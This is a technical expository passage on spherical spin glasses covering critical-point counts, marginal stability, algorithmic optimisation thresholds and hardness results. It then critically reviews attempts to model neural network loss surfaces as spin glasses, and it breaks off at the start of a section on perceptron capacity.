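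*When is the average number of saddle points typical?* (2023) shows that even a one-step Gibbs measure does not guarantee equal overlaps among all critical points. In mixtures of degree 3 and a higher degree, some saddles are correlated although the equilibrium states are not, and the average count of those saddles differs from the typical count. The overlap distribution of Gibbs samples is therefore not enough to justify using an average count of saddles.

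The replica count has no general proof. One of its assumptions was that correlations between gradients and Hessians at different critical points are negligible for large N. *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking* (2026) obtains the same formula without that assumption, but still uses replicas and assumes a particular form for the solution.

### How sharply the highest points curve

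The same mathematics determines whether the highest points are sharp peaks or have nearly flat directions. A maximum is marginally stable if its Hessian has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero. (Niedda and colleagues also use the term for a vanishing eigenvalue in the space of overlaps, as in the replicon test.)

Sellke (2024), in *On Marginal Stability in Low Temperature Spherical Spin Glasses*, relates the curvature to the last value, φ(1), of the optimal curve in the zero-temperature formula. At every point whose height is close enough to E*, the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues forms a semicircle with its upper edge near

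−φ(1)·(√ξ''(1) − 1/φ(1))².

This is zero exactly when φ(1) = 1/√ξ''(1), which is what Sellke means by full RSB behaviour at the endpoint. This equality holds whenever the overlaps fill an interval that ends at 1.

| Model | φ(1) | 1/√ξ''(1) | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| p=2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| p=3 | 0.344 | 0.408 | −0.072 |
| p=3 with field h=2 | 0.378 | 0.408 | −0.015 |
| 0.5t² + 0.5t⁴ | 0.344 | 0.378 | −0.024 |
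| 0.95t² + 0.05t⁴ | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0 |

The second and fourth models have the same maximum, 1.657, but the highest points of the mixed model are flatter. In the pure p=3 model, marginally stable critical points exist only near E_∞≈1.633, which is also the highest value the best known efficient algorithms reach.

The endpoint condition is slightly broader than full RSB in the usual sense. The p=2 model satisfies it with a single overlap. Sellke also gives a family of mixtures that satisfy it, proportional to −log(1−ρt) − ρt with 0<ρ<1, in which the optimal φ is a sloping straight line equal to 1/√ξ''. These models have one-step breaking, but their highest points are marginally stable.

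The position of the semicircle does not exclude a few larger eigenvalues, and a single one near zero would create a flat direction. For mixtures of even degrees, with or without a linear term, Sellke rules out such eigenvalues. The proof considers two copies of the system with an overlap just below 1. If a near-maximal point had an unexpectedly flat direction, one could move the copies apart along it and both would stay high. An upper bound on their maximum combined height, similar to Guerra's, shows that this cannot happen. In the pure models, including those of odd degree, the Kac–Rice count rules out these eigenvalues.

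Consider an even mixture without a field in which the semicircle ends below zero. For small δ, the points with H/N above E*−δ form separate clusters, each containing exactly one critical point, a maximum. Each cluster has a diameter of at most a constant times √(δN), and different clusters are at least a constant times √N apart. Langevin dynamics started from a Gibbs sample at low enough temperature stays near its starting point for a time exponential in N.

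Under full RSB near overlap 1, for any fixed δ, there are pairs of near-maximal points at every overlap in an interval ending at 1. Physicists predict that near-maximal points can form connected regions whose diameter is a fixed fraction of the sphere's, with H varying by only a bounded amount across each region.

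## How high an efficient algorithm can climb

Parisi's formula gives the maximum height of H but no way of finding a point that reaches it. For p=3, there are exponentially many maxima between 1.633N and 1.657N, yet random guessing would take exponential time to get near one. The best known efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows only as a power of N, get no higher than 1.633N.

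### Climbing outwards from the centre

H is a polynomial, so its formula also makes sense inside the sphere. Subag (2018), in *Following the ground-states of full-RSB spherical spin glasses*, used this to construct an ascent that starts at the centre of the ball and ends on the sphere. Choose a small number δ, such as 1/100, and repeat these steps 1/δ times:

1. At the current position x, compute the Hessian. Here this means the ordinary matrix of second derivatives of H, restricted to directions at right angles to x.
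2. Find a unit vector v along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at or near the top of the spectrum.
3. Choose between v and −v so that the gradient does not point against the step.
4. Move a distance √(δN) in that direction.

The first step from the centre can go in any direction. Each step is at right angles to the current position, so it adds δN to the position's squared length, and the last step lands on the sphere.

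To second order, a step raises H by at least ½δN times the chosen eigenvalue. At a point with squared length qN, the Hessian is a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2√ξ''(q) to 2√ξ''(q). The gain is therefore about δN√ξ''(q), and adding up the steps gives the algorithmic energy

E_alg = ∫_0^1 √ξ''(t) dt.

For p=3 the Taylor expansion ends at third order, and the third-order term is H evaluated at the step. This term is at most 1.657δ^(3/2)N in size, so all the steps together contribute an error of at most 1.657√δ·N, which vanishes as δ shrinks.

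The algorithm chooses its position by looking at H, so the Hessian there could be atypical. Subag therefore controls the Hessian at every point of the ball at once. With probability exponentially close to 1, every Hessian has a positive fraction of its eigenvalues above 2√ξ''(q)−ε, and at most a fixed number K above 2√ξ''(q)+ε. This is possible because the chance that a positive fraction of the eigenvalues at a given point is far from its typical position is only about e^(−cN²), while e^(CN) points are enough to cover the ball finely.

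For a mixture of highest degree p, the running time is proportional to N^p, which is also roughly the number of coefficients the algorithm has to read.

### Why it reaches the top under full RSB

The ascent imitates the tree of clusters in Parisi's solution. The clusters' centres lie inside the ball, and each is close to the highest point on the sphere of its own radius. The gradient along the sphere is nearly zero at such a point, so the algorithm follows the Hessian instead, as Subag explains.

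Suppose the overlaps fill an interval that starts at q. A cluster centre with squared length qN then has many successors slightly further out, in nearly orthogonal directions. The gradient cannot have a large component along many orthogonal directions, so for most successors the rise in H comes from the Hessian. At most K of the Hessian's eigenvalues exceed the edge of the semicircle, so the maximum of H/N on the inner spheres rises by at most √ξ''(q) per unit of q. The ascent climbs at exactly this rate. If the overlaps fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, the ascent stays close to the maximum on every sphere, and E_alg = E*.

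Where the overlaps have a gap, the next centres on the tree are a fixed distance further out, and the second derivatives at the current point no longer determine the value of H at those centres. In a pure model, the straight line from the origin to the highest point also stays at the maximum on every sphere it crosses, because H changes only by a scale factor along it. But following that line requires knowing the highest point in advance.

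The zero-temperature formula gives the same answer. There E* is the minimum of ½∫[ξ''φ + 1/φ] over curves φ that have to be concave. If one drops that requirement, the best curve is φ = 1/√ξ'', and the minimum is E_alg. In other words, E_alg is Parisi's formula without the rule that the distribution function in it never decreases. The two values agree when 1/√ξ'' is concave, the criterion for full RSB given earlier. (A straight line also counts as concave, so the ascent reaches the top of Sellke's mixtures −log(1−ρt)−ρt, which have only one-step breaking.)

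Huang and Sellke (2021), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses*, work out the formula with a field h. If ξ''(1) ≤ ξ'(1)+h², the replica-symmetric value √(ξ'(1)+h²) is both the maximum and the algorithmic energy. Otherwise

E_alg = q̂√ξ''(q̂) + ∫_q̂^1 √ξ''(t) dt, where h² + ξ'(q̂) = q̂ξ''(q̂).

For p=3 and h=1, an efficient algorithm can reach 1.9912, while the maximum is at most 1.9914. A field of h=1 therefore almost closes the gap, well below the h=√3 at which the landscape becomes trivial.

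Landscapes with the most intricate form of symmetry breaking are the easiest to optimise, which researchers did not always expect. *Optimization of random cost functions and statistical physics* (Montanari, 2024) discusses survey propagation, an algorithm that Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina built on the one-step theory in 2002 and tested on random logical formulas. Their early papers suggested that such methods could find near-optimal points in one-step landscapes, but later rigorous work makes this unlikely.

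### Three answers for p=3

For the pure models the integral is E_alg = 2√((p−1)/p), which is also E_∞, the height below which nearly all critical points are saddles.

| p | Replica-symmetric value | E* | E_alg | E_alg as a share of E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.657 | 1.633 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.794 | 1.732 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 3.162 | 2.135 | 1.897 | 88.9% |
| 100 | 10.000 | 2.731 | 1.990 | 72.9% |

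For p=3, the maximum of H/N is E* = 1.657, and a known polynomial-time algorithm reaches E_alg = 1.633. If every pair of near-maximal samples had the same overlap, the maximum would be 1.732. At N=10,000, the gap between E* and E_alg is about 240 units of H, more than twice the typical size of H at a random point. As p grows, E* increases without limit, but E_alg never exceeds 2.

The algorithmic energy E_alg depends on the whole curve ξ'', so an algorithm can fall further short of the maximum in one model than in another with the same maximum. For example, the mixture 0.5t²+0.5t⁴ has the same maximum as the pure p=3 model, but its E_alg is 1.655 instead of 1.633.

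Optimisation also reaches much higher points than sampling. At T≈0.866, where physicists expect sampling from the p=3 model to become hard, a typical sample has a height of 1.155N. The ascent can reach 1.633N because it doesn't need to find a typical point of any given height. Huang and Sellke conclude that optimisation depends on whether special, densely branching groups of high points exist, even if most points of the same height are isolated.

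### The parallel algorithm for ±1 spins

With ±1 spins, the search must end at a corner of a cube, and a step along a top eigenvector can leave the cube. In 2019 Andrea Montanari solved this problem for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with approximate message passing. Each iteration takes the gradient of H, subtracts suitable multiples of earlier iterates, and applies a function to each coordinate. The subtraction removes the correlations that build up because every iteration uses the same H, so the coordinates behave like Gaussian variables with computable covariances.

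As Montanari explains, the functions are chosen so that each increment is again at right angles to the current position, so the iterates move outwards from the centre of the cube along something like a branch of the tree. Ahmed El Alaoui, Montanari and Mark Sellke extended the method to general mixtures. The height it reaches is the minimum of Parisi's functional for ±1 spins, again with the function in it allowed to decrease, provided that this minimum exists.

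For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, this equals the true maximum of about 0.763 if the zero-temperature overlaps have no gap. That was an assumption in 2019, but the 2026 theorems of Lopatto and H.-B. Chen described earlier show that the overlaps fill the whole interval, so the algorithm gets within any chosen fraction of the maximum. Montanari reports that semidefinite programming, a standard way of replacing a hard problem with a convex one, achieves about 83% of the maximum.

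Subag conjectured that a Hessian ascent would also work for ±1 spins if one added a suitable correction to H, and David Jekel, Juspreet Singh Sandhu and Jonathan Shi have since proved this for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

### Why stable algorithms cannot go higher

No known efficient algorithm beats E_alg, and Huang and Sellke proved that a large class of algorithms, called Lipschitz algorithms, cannot. An algorithm is Lipschitz if the distance between its outputs for any two Hamiltonians is at most L times the Euclidean distance between their coefficient vectors, where L does not grow with N. The class includes gradient descent and approximate message passing with a fixed number of iterations, methods that use higher derivatives, and a version of Langevin dynamics run for a fixed time.

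The proof extends an idea that David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced in 2014. A model has the overlap gap property if no two near-optimal points have a certain intermediate overlap, such as 0.5. Suppose a stable algorithm keeps finding near-optimal points as H changes gradually into an independent copy of itself. Its output also changes gradually, so in a model without a preferred direction, the overlap between the current output and the first one falls from 1 to about 0, passing through 0.5. A version of the gap property that compares points of two correlated Hamiltonians rules this out, so the algorithm must fail to find a near-optimal point at some stage.

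This argument works only near the maximum. At somewhat lower heights, which may still be above E_alg, pairs with every overlap exist. Huang and Sellke therefore consider a tree of points instead of a pair. They take many correlated copies of H, one for each leaf of a tree, and run the same algorithm on all of them. Two copies are more strongly correlated the later their branches split. For a Lipschitz algorithm, the correlation of two Hamiltonians almost exactly determines the overlap of the two outputs. By choosing the correlations, they can therefore make the outputs form a tree with almost any desired overlaps.

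If the algorithm reached E_alg+ε, large, densely branching trees would exist with every leaf at that height. An upper bound similar to Guerra's rules these trees out. For a single copy of H, the function in Parisi's formula cannot decrease. For a tree of copies, the bound contains this function multiplied by a factor that falls at each branching, and with enough branching the product can take almost any shape. The bound can therefore be made arbitrarily close to E_alg.

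The converse also holds. If Subag's ascent takes several orthogonal directions at each step instead of one, it produces a branching tree whose leaves all reach E_alg. These trees therefore exist up to the height that Lipschitz algorithms can reach and no further. Simpler arrangements would not be enough for the proof, because when E_alg is less than E* in a model without a field, any fixed arrangement with limited branching still occurs slightly above E_alg.

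The probability that a Lipschitz algorithm beats E_alg by a fixed amount is at most e^(−cN). No bound that covers all Lipschitz algorithms can decay faster than exponentially in N, because even an algorithm that returns the same point for every H succeeds with exponentially small probability. For p=3, the probability that H exceeds 1.64N at a given point is about e^(−1.34N).

The 2021 theorem covers only mixtures of even degrees. Sellke notes in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023) that later work with Huang removed this restriction for the pure models, so 1.633 is also the limit for Lipschitz algorithms when p=3.

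### Algorithms outside the Lipschitz class

Subag's ascent is not Lipschitz, because when the two largest eigenvalues of a Hessian cross, a tiny change in H can make the top eigenvector jump to a completely different direction. This does not affect the threshold E_alg, because a Lipschitz message-passing algorithm also reaches it on the sphere. Huang and Sellke outline a separate branching argument for a class of methods that includes a natural variant of the ascent.

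Nobody has proved that E_alg is the limit for all polynomial-time algorithms, and such a proof would also show that P≠NP. Researchers therefore try to rule out larger classes of algorithms one at a time. One important class is low-degree polynomial algorithms, in which each output coordinate is a polynomial of limited degree in the coefficients of H.

Sellke proved in *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (2025) that for every pure model with p≥3, polynomials of any fixed degree have a vanishing chance of exceeding E_alg. The theorem covers all algorithms whose output changes little on average when H changes slightly, which is a weaker condition than being Lipschitz because the output may occasionally jump.

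Sellke's proof turns any such algorithm into a Lipschitz one. In a pure model, every point above E_alg with a small gradient is a well, meaning that H curves downwards there in all but a bounded number of directions. If an algorithm gets above E_alg, gradient ascent can therefore move its output to a well. The proof starts from the well found this way for an independent Hamiltonian H' and slowly changes H' into H. The well also moves slowly, and its position at each step is nearly determined, except in the few directions where H' did not curve downwards. Following the well is a Lipschitz procedure, so it cannot end above E_alg.

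By a common rule of thumb, polynomials of degree D are about as powerful as algorithms that run for time e^D. A running time of N^k then corresponds to a degree of order log N, so a theorem about fixed degrees falls short of covering polynomial time. For ±1 spins and even p≥4, Huang and Sellke have ruled out all degrees that grow more slowly than N, but only for heights close to the maximum. Nobody has extended this result down to the exact threshold. For mixed models, even the fixed-degree result is missing, because a point above E_alg need not lead to a well.

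An overlap gap does not guarantee hardness. Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, mention two exceptions. XOR-SAT, a system of linear equations in variables that are 0 or 1, can have an overlap gap, but Gaussian elimination solves it quickly. The second exception is finding the shortest path in a network with random edge lengths, where the probability that the gap is absent falls only about as fast as log log N/log N. In spin glasses that probability is exponentially small in N. Huang and Sellke tentatively suggest trusting an overlap gap as a sign of hardness only when the probability falls faster than any power of N. This condition rules out the shortest-path example but not XOR-SAT. No comparable algebraic shortcut is known for spin glasses, so the evidence that E_alg is a real barrier is good, but it is not a proof.

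### Langevin dynamics in the pure models

Hessian ascent, which starts at the centre of a ball and computes top eigenvectors, was designed for spin glasses and is not used to train neural networks. Gradient descent (ascent, in the present convention) and its noisy version, Langevin dynamics, are much closer to common practice.

In 1993 Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan predicted that low-temperature Langevin dynamics in the pure models climbs to E_∞ and no higher on timescales that don't grow with N. Sellke proved this in a 2023 paper. When N is taken large first, and then the running time and the inverse temperature β, the height reached tends to 2√((p−1)/p)·N, which for p=3 is again 1.633N.

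The lower bound holds because, below E_∞, any point with a small gradient has upward curvature in a positive fraction of directions. Noise pushes the dynamics slightly away from such a point, and displacements along the upward directions then grow exponentially. Sellke shows that this produces a net gain in H of at least N/β within a time of order 1/β. The argument works from every starting point, even one chosen with full knowledge of H. After the climb, the height stays above E_∞−η for a time exponential in N.

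For the upper bound, Sellke approximates the dynamics with a Lipschitz algorithm, so the branching argument applies. This requires a starting point chosen independently of H and a fixed running time. The theorem therefore does not rule out a slow further rise over times that grow with N.

Less is known about the case without noise. Gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps is Lipschitz, so it cannot exceed 1.633N for p=3, but Sellke could not prove that it gets that far in a time independent of N. Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature β for time T corresponds to noiseless ascent for time βT, which goes to infinity as the noise disappears.

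If N is instead fixed and noiseless ascent runs forever, it almost always ends at a local maximum. The earlier count of critical points shows that for p=3 and any fixed ε > 0, with high probability, no local maximum lies below (1.633 − ε)N. The final height is then at least about 1.633N, but reaching it might take time that grows with N.

### Mixed models, where the starting temperature can matter

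Dynamics that starts from a point independent of H should stop climbing where the semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues just touches zero. If more eigenvalues were positive, it could still climb, and wells seem to be out of reach. Huang and Sellke's 2025 paper proves the claim about wells for every spherical mixture without a field, showing that Langevin dynamics run for a fixed time has only an exponentially small chance of being in one.

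The semicircle touches zero when the outward rate of growth r equals 2√ξ''(1), which fixes the height only in a pure model. For a mixed example, take

ξ(t) = ½t³ + ½t⁴,

and let E₃ and E₄ be the contributions of the two degrees to H/N. Then E = E₃+E₄ and r = 3E₃+4E₄. Since ξ''(1)=9, the condition is 3E₃+4E₄ = 6, or

E = 2 − E₄/3.

The dynamics can stop at a higher point when more of the height comes from the degree-3 term. By the Kac–Rice formula, the average number of critical points that satisfy this condition grows exponentially at all heights between about 1.644N and 1.716N, and most of them are near 1.680N.

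In mixed models, Sellke's methods still give lower and upper bounds on the energy that low-temperature Langevin dynamics reaches, but the two bounds are no longer equal. The lower bound is the energy of the lowest approximate local maxima, and the upper bound is E_alg.

| Height divided by N | Pure p=3 | ½t³ + ½t⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point | 1.657 | 1.733 |
| Hessian ascent | 1.633 | 1.700 |
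| Langevin dynamics at low temperature, fixed time | 1.633 | between 1.644 and 1.700 |
| Gradient ascent, fixed time | at most 1.633 | at most 1.700 |

Giampaolo Folena, Silvio Franz and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi (2020) found evidence that mixed models may have no single final height. According to Sellke's account, their simulations first ran the dynamics at a high temperature, then switched to gradient ascent without noise. The height they approached depended on the temperature of the first phase. In pure models, a first phase of this kind does not change the limiting height of low-temperature Langevin dynamics if its duration is fixed.

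The formula for E above allows such an effect, since a different starting temperature could change how much each degree contributes to the final height. The upper bound still applies if both phases last for a fixed time, so no starting temperature can take the dynamics above 1.700N in this example. It is not known whether any starting temperature reaches that height. Sellke writes that for mixed models it is unclear what final energy to expect "even heuristically".

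## Deriving a spherical spin glass from a network's loss

These limits on algorithms matter for machine learning only if a network's loss resembles a spherical spin glass. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to derive this resemblance from the network itself. They wanted to explain why large networks gave very similar results from one run to the next, even though their losses have many local minima, while small networks in the 1980s and 1990s had a reputation for training unreliably.

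### The output as a sum over paths

The derivation starts from a fully connected network that has a single output and sorts its inputs into two classes. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let p be the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has p=2.

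A ReLU in effect multiplies its input by 1 or 0. One can therefore expand the output Y into a sum over all paths that lead from an input to the output through one unit in each layer. Up to a normalising constant,

Y = Σ (input) × (activity) × w_1 w_2 … w_p,

where the w's are the weights along the path. The activity is 1 if every ReLU on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, two hidden units and all the ReLUs on, for example, there are four paths and

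Y = x_1 a_11 b_1 + x_1 a_12 b_2 + x_2 a_21 b_1 + x_2 a_22 b_2.

The expansion is exact. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, Y is a polynomial in which every term contains a product of p weights, as in the pure p-spin Hamiltonian. But the Hamiltonian's coefficients are independent random numbers, while the same few inputs recur throughout the coefficients of Y.

### From paths to a pure spin glass

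Choromanska and colleagues close this gap with a series of assumptions. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output illustrates how much each assumption changes. It has 20,100 weights and a million paths, with p = 3.

1. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and every path has its own. In the example, 10,000 paths start at each input and all carry the same number. The assumption replaces the 100 numbers of a real input with a million independent ones.
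2. Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the inputs and the weights. Averaging over the activity then multiplies every term by the same constant, and the ReLUs disappear from the formula.
3. The network has only a few distinct weights, which it uses over and over, and every ordered choice of p of them occurs on equally many paths. If there are Λ distinct weights and Λ^p paths, each choice occurs exactly once. In the example, Λ=100.
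4. The squares of the distinct weights add up to a fixed number, so the weights lie on a sphere.
5. The loss is linear in Y. For the absolute loss |Y_t − Y|, the label Y_t is S or −S, where S is the largest value Y can take, so the loss is S−Y or S+Y. For the hinge loss max(0, 1−Y_t·Y), a coin flip independent of Y replaces the maximum.

Apart from constants, what remains of the loss is

Λ^(−(p−1)/2) Σ X_{i_1…i_p} w_{i_1} … w_{i_p},

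where each index runs from 1 to Λ. This is the pure p-spin Hamiltonian with Λ in place of N, and its degree is the number of weight layers.

The third assumption has some empirical support. Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's parameters were redundant. They also trained a network on a subset of the handwritten digits in MNIST, allowing each weight only three possible values, and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. In that experiment, however, training could change which of the three values each weight took. In the reduction, the pattern of repeated weights must stay fixed and training can change only the Λ values, which in the example leaves 100 adjustable numbers out of 20,100.

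The even spread of the weights is also only approximate. Choromanska and colleagues prove that if every choice of weights occurs between 1/c and c times as often as it would under an even spread, the simplified output has a correlation of at least 1/c² with the original, which is only 0.25 for c = 2. Even a correlation close to 1 would not ensure that the two functions have similar critical points, which depend on gradients rather than values.

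### What the depth implies for replicas

With one hidden layer, the reduction gives the p=2 model. The replica-symmetric free energy of this model is exact at every temperature, and the model's only local maxima are its two global maxima, which are at opposite points on the sphere. With two or more hidden layers, p is at least 3, and the model has one-step replica symmetry breaking at low temperature. Two near-optimal sets of weights are then either almost the same or almost orthogonal.

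Every path crosses all p layers, so the mixture has a single term and full RSB never occurs. This matters for training, because full RSB is the case in which efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. With a single term, replica symmetry describes the near-optimal weights only for the shallowest networks. A network with connections that skip layers has paths of different lengths, so similar assumptions would lead to a mixed model. Its form of symmetry breaking would depend on the weight of each degree.

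### The predicted band of losses

Choromanska and colleagues based their prediction on Auffinger and colleagues' count of critical points. In the present convention, nearly all critical points below the height E_∞ are saddles with many upward directions, and there are none above E_0. They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, escapes these saddles and ends in the band between the two heights, and that all the critical points it finds there are local minima of the loss that do well on new data. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long, but they considered it irrelevant in practice because the global minimum often leads to overfitting.

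In the pure models this band is the gap between E_alg and the maximum. Its width is zero for p=2, small for p=3, and 27% of the maximum height for p=100.

Most of the maxima are close to E_∞, where low-temperature Langevin dynamics also stops. The model therefore explains why different training runs should end at nearly the same loss. For deep networks, where the band is wide, it explains much less convincingly why that loss should be close to the best possible one.

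### What the experiments measured

To test the prediction, Choromanska and colleagues ran SGD on spin glasses of dimension 25 to 500, from 1,000 random starting points for each dimension. In low dimensions many runs ended at poor local minima. As the dimension grew, the final values concentrated around E_∞.

For comparison, they trained 1,000 networks on MNIST images shrunk to 10×10 pixels. Each had one hidden layer, with 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units, and trained for 200 passes through the data. The average loss changes with network size, so they divided the losses by a fitted curve before comparing their spread. Even after this rescaling, the test losses were less spread out for larger networks. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.

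They also checked that SGD had not stopped at bad saddles. They computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at the final points and set those smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. In networks with 10 to 100 hidden units, at most about 1% of the eigenvalues were then negative. Simulated annealing, which uses no gradients, did no better than SGD on a subset of the data.

These results support the practical claim that large networks are less sensitive to their starting point. They are weak evidence for a spin glass, because many models would predict less variation in larger networks, where averages over more units fluctuate less. The networks tested also had only one hidden layer, which makes p equal to 2, so the band has no width and the spin glass has no poor local maxima in any dimension. If the small networks did get stuck in poor minima, the corresponding spin glass can't explain it. Testing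 the band would require at least two hidden layers.

### Dropping the assumptions

Later that year, *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015) called several of the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether anyone could drop some of them and still connect the two models. Kawaguchi (2016) recounts in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that Choromanska and her coauthors counted seven assumptions and objected to two in particular: that paths do not share inputs, and that a path's activity does not depend on the data.

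Kawaguchi discarded five of the seven assumptions. He still assumed that every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs and weights, but he let the paths share their inputs as they do in a real network. Averaging over the activity still removes the ReLUs and leaves a deep linear network, whose output is the input multiplied by each weight matrix in turn. For the squared loss, and under mild conditions on the data, he proved that every local minimum of such a network's loss is global and that all other critical points are saddles.

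Some of these saddles can still slow training. With one weight per layer, an input of 1 and a label of 1, the loss of a two-layer network is ½(w_1w_2 − 1)². Its Hessian at the origin has an eigenvalue of −1, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. With three layers the loss is ½(w_1w_2w_3 − 1)². The origin is still a saddle, but every second derivative is zero there, so the Hessian can't be used to find a direction in which the loss decreases.

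The two reductions treat the ReLUs in the same way, but for p≥3 the spin glass has exponentially many local minima that are not global, while the deep linear network has none. Depth and an average over ReLUs are therefore not enough to produce a rugged landscape. The ruggedness must come from the extra assumptions in the spin-glass reduction, above all the independent inputs, which supply the million random coefficients in the example.

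Kawaguchi's result also does not describe real networks. The theorem averages the output over the activity before comparing it with the label, but in a real network, which ReLUs are on depends on the input, and this dependence is what lets the network compute nonlinear functions. Kawaguchi acknowledges that a gap between theory and practice remains.

### Other activation functions

The 2015 derivation also relies on the ReLU, but many networks use other activation functions. If the spin glass appeared only for ReLUs, it would look like an artefact of the algebra. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2021) therefore repeats the derivation for any activation function that a piecewise linear function can approximate well.

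Each piece has a slope and an intercept. The slopes only change the activity factors. A nonzero intercept adds a constant at a hidden unit, which creates new paths that start at that unit instead of at an input. These paths are shorter and carry no random input, so the Hamiltonian gains a deterministic part. Before normalisation it becomes

Σ X_{i_1…i_p} w_{i_1} … w_{i_p} + Σ_ℓ c_ℓ (w_1 + … + w_Λ)^(p−ℓ),

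where ℓ runs from 1 to p and the constants c_ℓ depend on the activation function.

At a typical point on the sphere, the sum of the weights is about √Λ in size. The deterministic part is then at most of order Λ^((p−1)/2), while the random part is of order Λ^(p/2). This fits the main result of Baskerville and colleagues, that the average number of critical points grows at the same exponential rate as before. The activation function affects only the factor in front of the exponential. Their method gives less precise information about the saddles. In the highest layer, where the ReLU model has only maxima, they cannot exclude saddles with one or two upward directions.

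The region near the point where all the weights are equal needs care, because the sum of the weights there is of order Λ and, for p≥3, the deterministic part can be at least as large as the random part.

Baskerville and colleagues conclude that the spin glass does not depend on a peculiarity of ReLUs, which strengthens the 2015 argument. They also conclude that the model is almost completely insensitive to the choice of activation function, even though that choice can make a large difference to training in practice.

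Baskerville and colleagues also tested the assumption about path activity, which they consider the weakest. If it were true, every ReLU would be on for about the same fraction of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a probability of one half, these fractions should differ by only about 0.005 between units. The researchers measured them in a five-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, using both random inputs and MNIST digits. The fractions clustered fairly tightly in the fully connected network with random weights and inputs, but varied widely in all other cases, including every trained network.

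### Curvature in trained networks

The spin glass model also predicts that, at the height where training should stop, the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian follow a semicircle distribution whose lower edge is at zero. Only about 0.2% of them would lie in the hundredth of the range closest to zero, and none would lie far above the rest.

Real networks have very different spectra. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) reviews measurements that found a few very large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Even with the large ones removed, the rest do not form a semicircle. Choromanska and colleagues themselves wrote in 2015 that the minima of large networks tend to have many eigenvalues near zero, which their model does not reproduce.

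Baskerville offers a partial defence. In small networks trained on MNIST, and in the last layer of a larger image classifier, the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues follow the statistics of the Gaussian random matrices behind the spin glass. But many kinds of large random matrix share these statistics, so the agreement is not specific to spin glasses. Counting critical points also requires the average of log|λ| over the whole spectrum, which depends on the overall distribution of eigenvalues, and that distribution does not match.

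The thesis also argues that the determinants of many kinds of random matrix behave regularly enough to make the number of critical points exponentially large or small. If so, a more realistic Hessian could also produce regions with very few poor minima. But the heights E_∞ and E_0 come from the semicircle law, and there is no reason to expect the same heights with a different Hessian.

### Labels and zero loss

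Kawaguchi points out that the reduced loss no longer contains the labels. Correct labels and random ones would give the same landscape, so the model cannot represent a pattern in the data. Adding more examples does not change this, because the average of m independent losses of this kind is again a p-spin Hamiltonian, only smaller by a factor of √m. A new example has its own independent coefficients, so the expected test loss is the same for every set of weights. The model therefore cannot support the conjecture that the minima in the band do well on new data, even though the experiments measured test loss.

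The model also overstates how hard it is to fit the training data perfectly. With the absolute loss S−Y, zero loss means reaching the highest point on the sphere. With two or more hidden layers, the best known efficient algorithms reach only a lower point. Yet networks with many more parameters than examples regularly reach a training loss close to zero. The 2015 reply, that the global minimum tends to overfit anyway, is less convincing now, since Baskerville notes that very large networks can make many passes through their data without overfitting.

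*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review by Huang and Deng (2026), describes a different geometry for such networks. The global minima form connected surfaces instead of isolated points, partly because many different weights compute the same function. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Researchers have also found paths of nearly zero loss between separately trained solutions. The review cites a theorem of Nguyen that, in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations, the weights with loss at or below any chosen value form a connected set. In the p=3 spin glass, by contrast, any path from the highest point to another maximum must drop by an amount proportional to Λ.

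Huang and Deng conclude that the assumptions behind the spin-glass analogy "remain unverified for practical architectures". This is too mild for the assumption that each path has an independent input, which fails in every fully connected network because paths that start at the same input share its value.

Many researchers have stopped trying to derive a spin glass from a network. *A Spin Glass Model for the Loss Surfaces of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2021) reports that they now often propose a simple random function directly, sometimes with an added signal for the algorithm to find. The paper models two networks, one that generates images and one that tries to detect the fakes, as two interacting spherical spin glasses. It makes no new attempt to justify the spin glass as a model of a single network, and defends it as a tractable example of a complicated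 high-dimensional random function.

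## Replica symmetry in learning problems that keep the data

The 2015 path-sum derivation lost the labels because it gave every path its own random input. One can instead keep the network unchanged, constrain its weights to a sphere, and let only the training examples be random. The loss is then a random function of the weights, and one can average over the data with replicas. This function is usually not Gaussian, but the calculation still leads to an overlap matrix.

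Elizabeth Gardner introduced this approach in 1988 for the perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. Take P = αN training examples, each with N independent standard normal inputs x and a label y that is +1 or −1 by a coin flip. A weight vector w of squared length N stores an example with margin κ if

y(w·x)/√N ≥ κ.

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the question is how many examples the network can memorise. Let Z be the fraction of weight vectors on the sphere that store all P examples. The capacity is the value of α above which no weight vector stores them all.

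### From examples to overlaps

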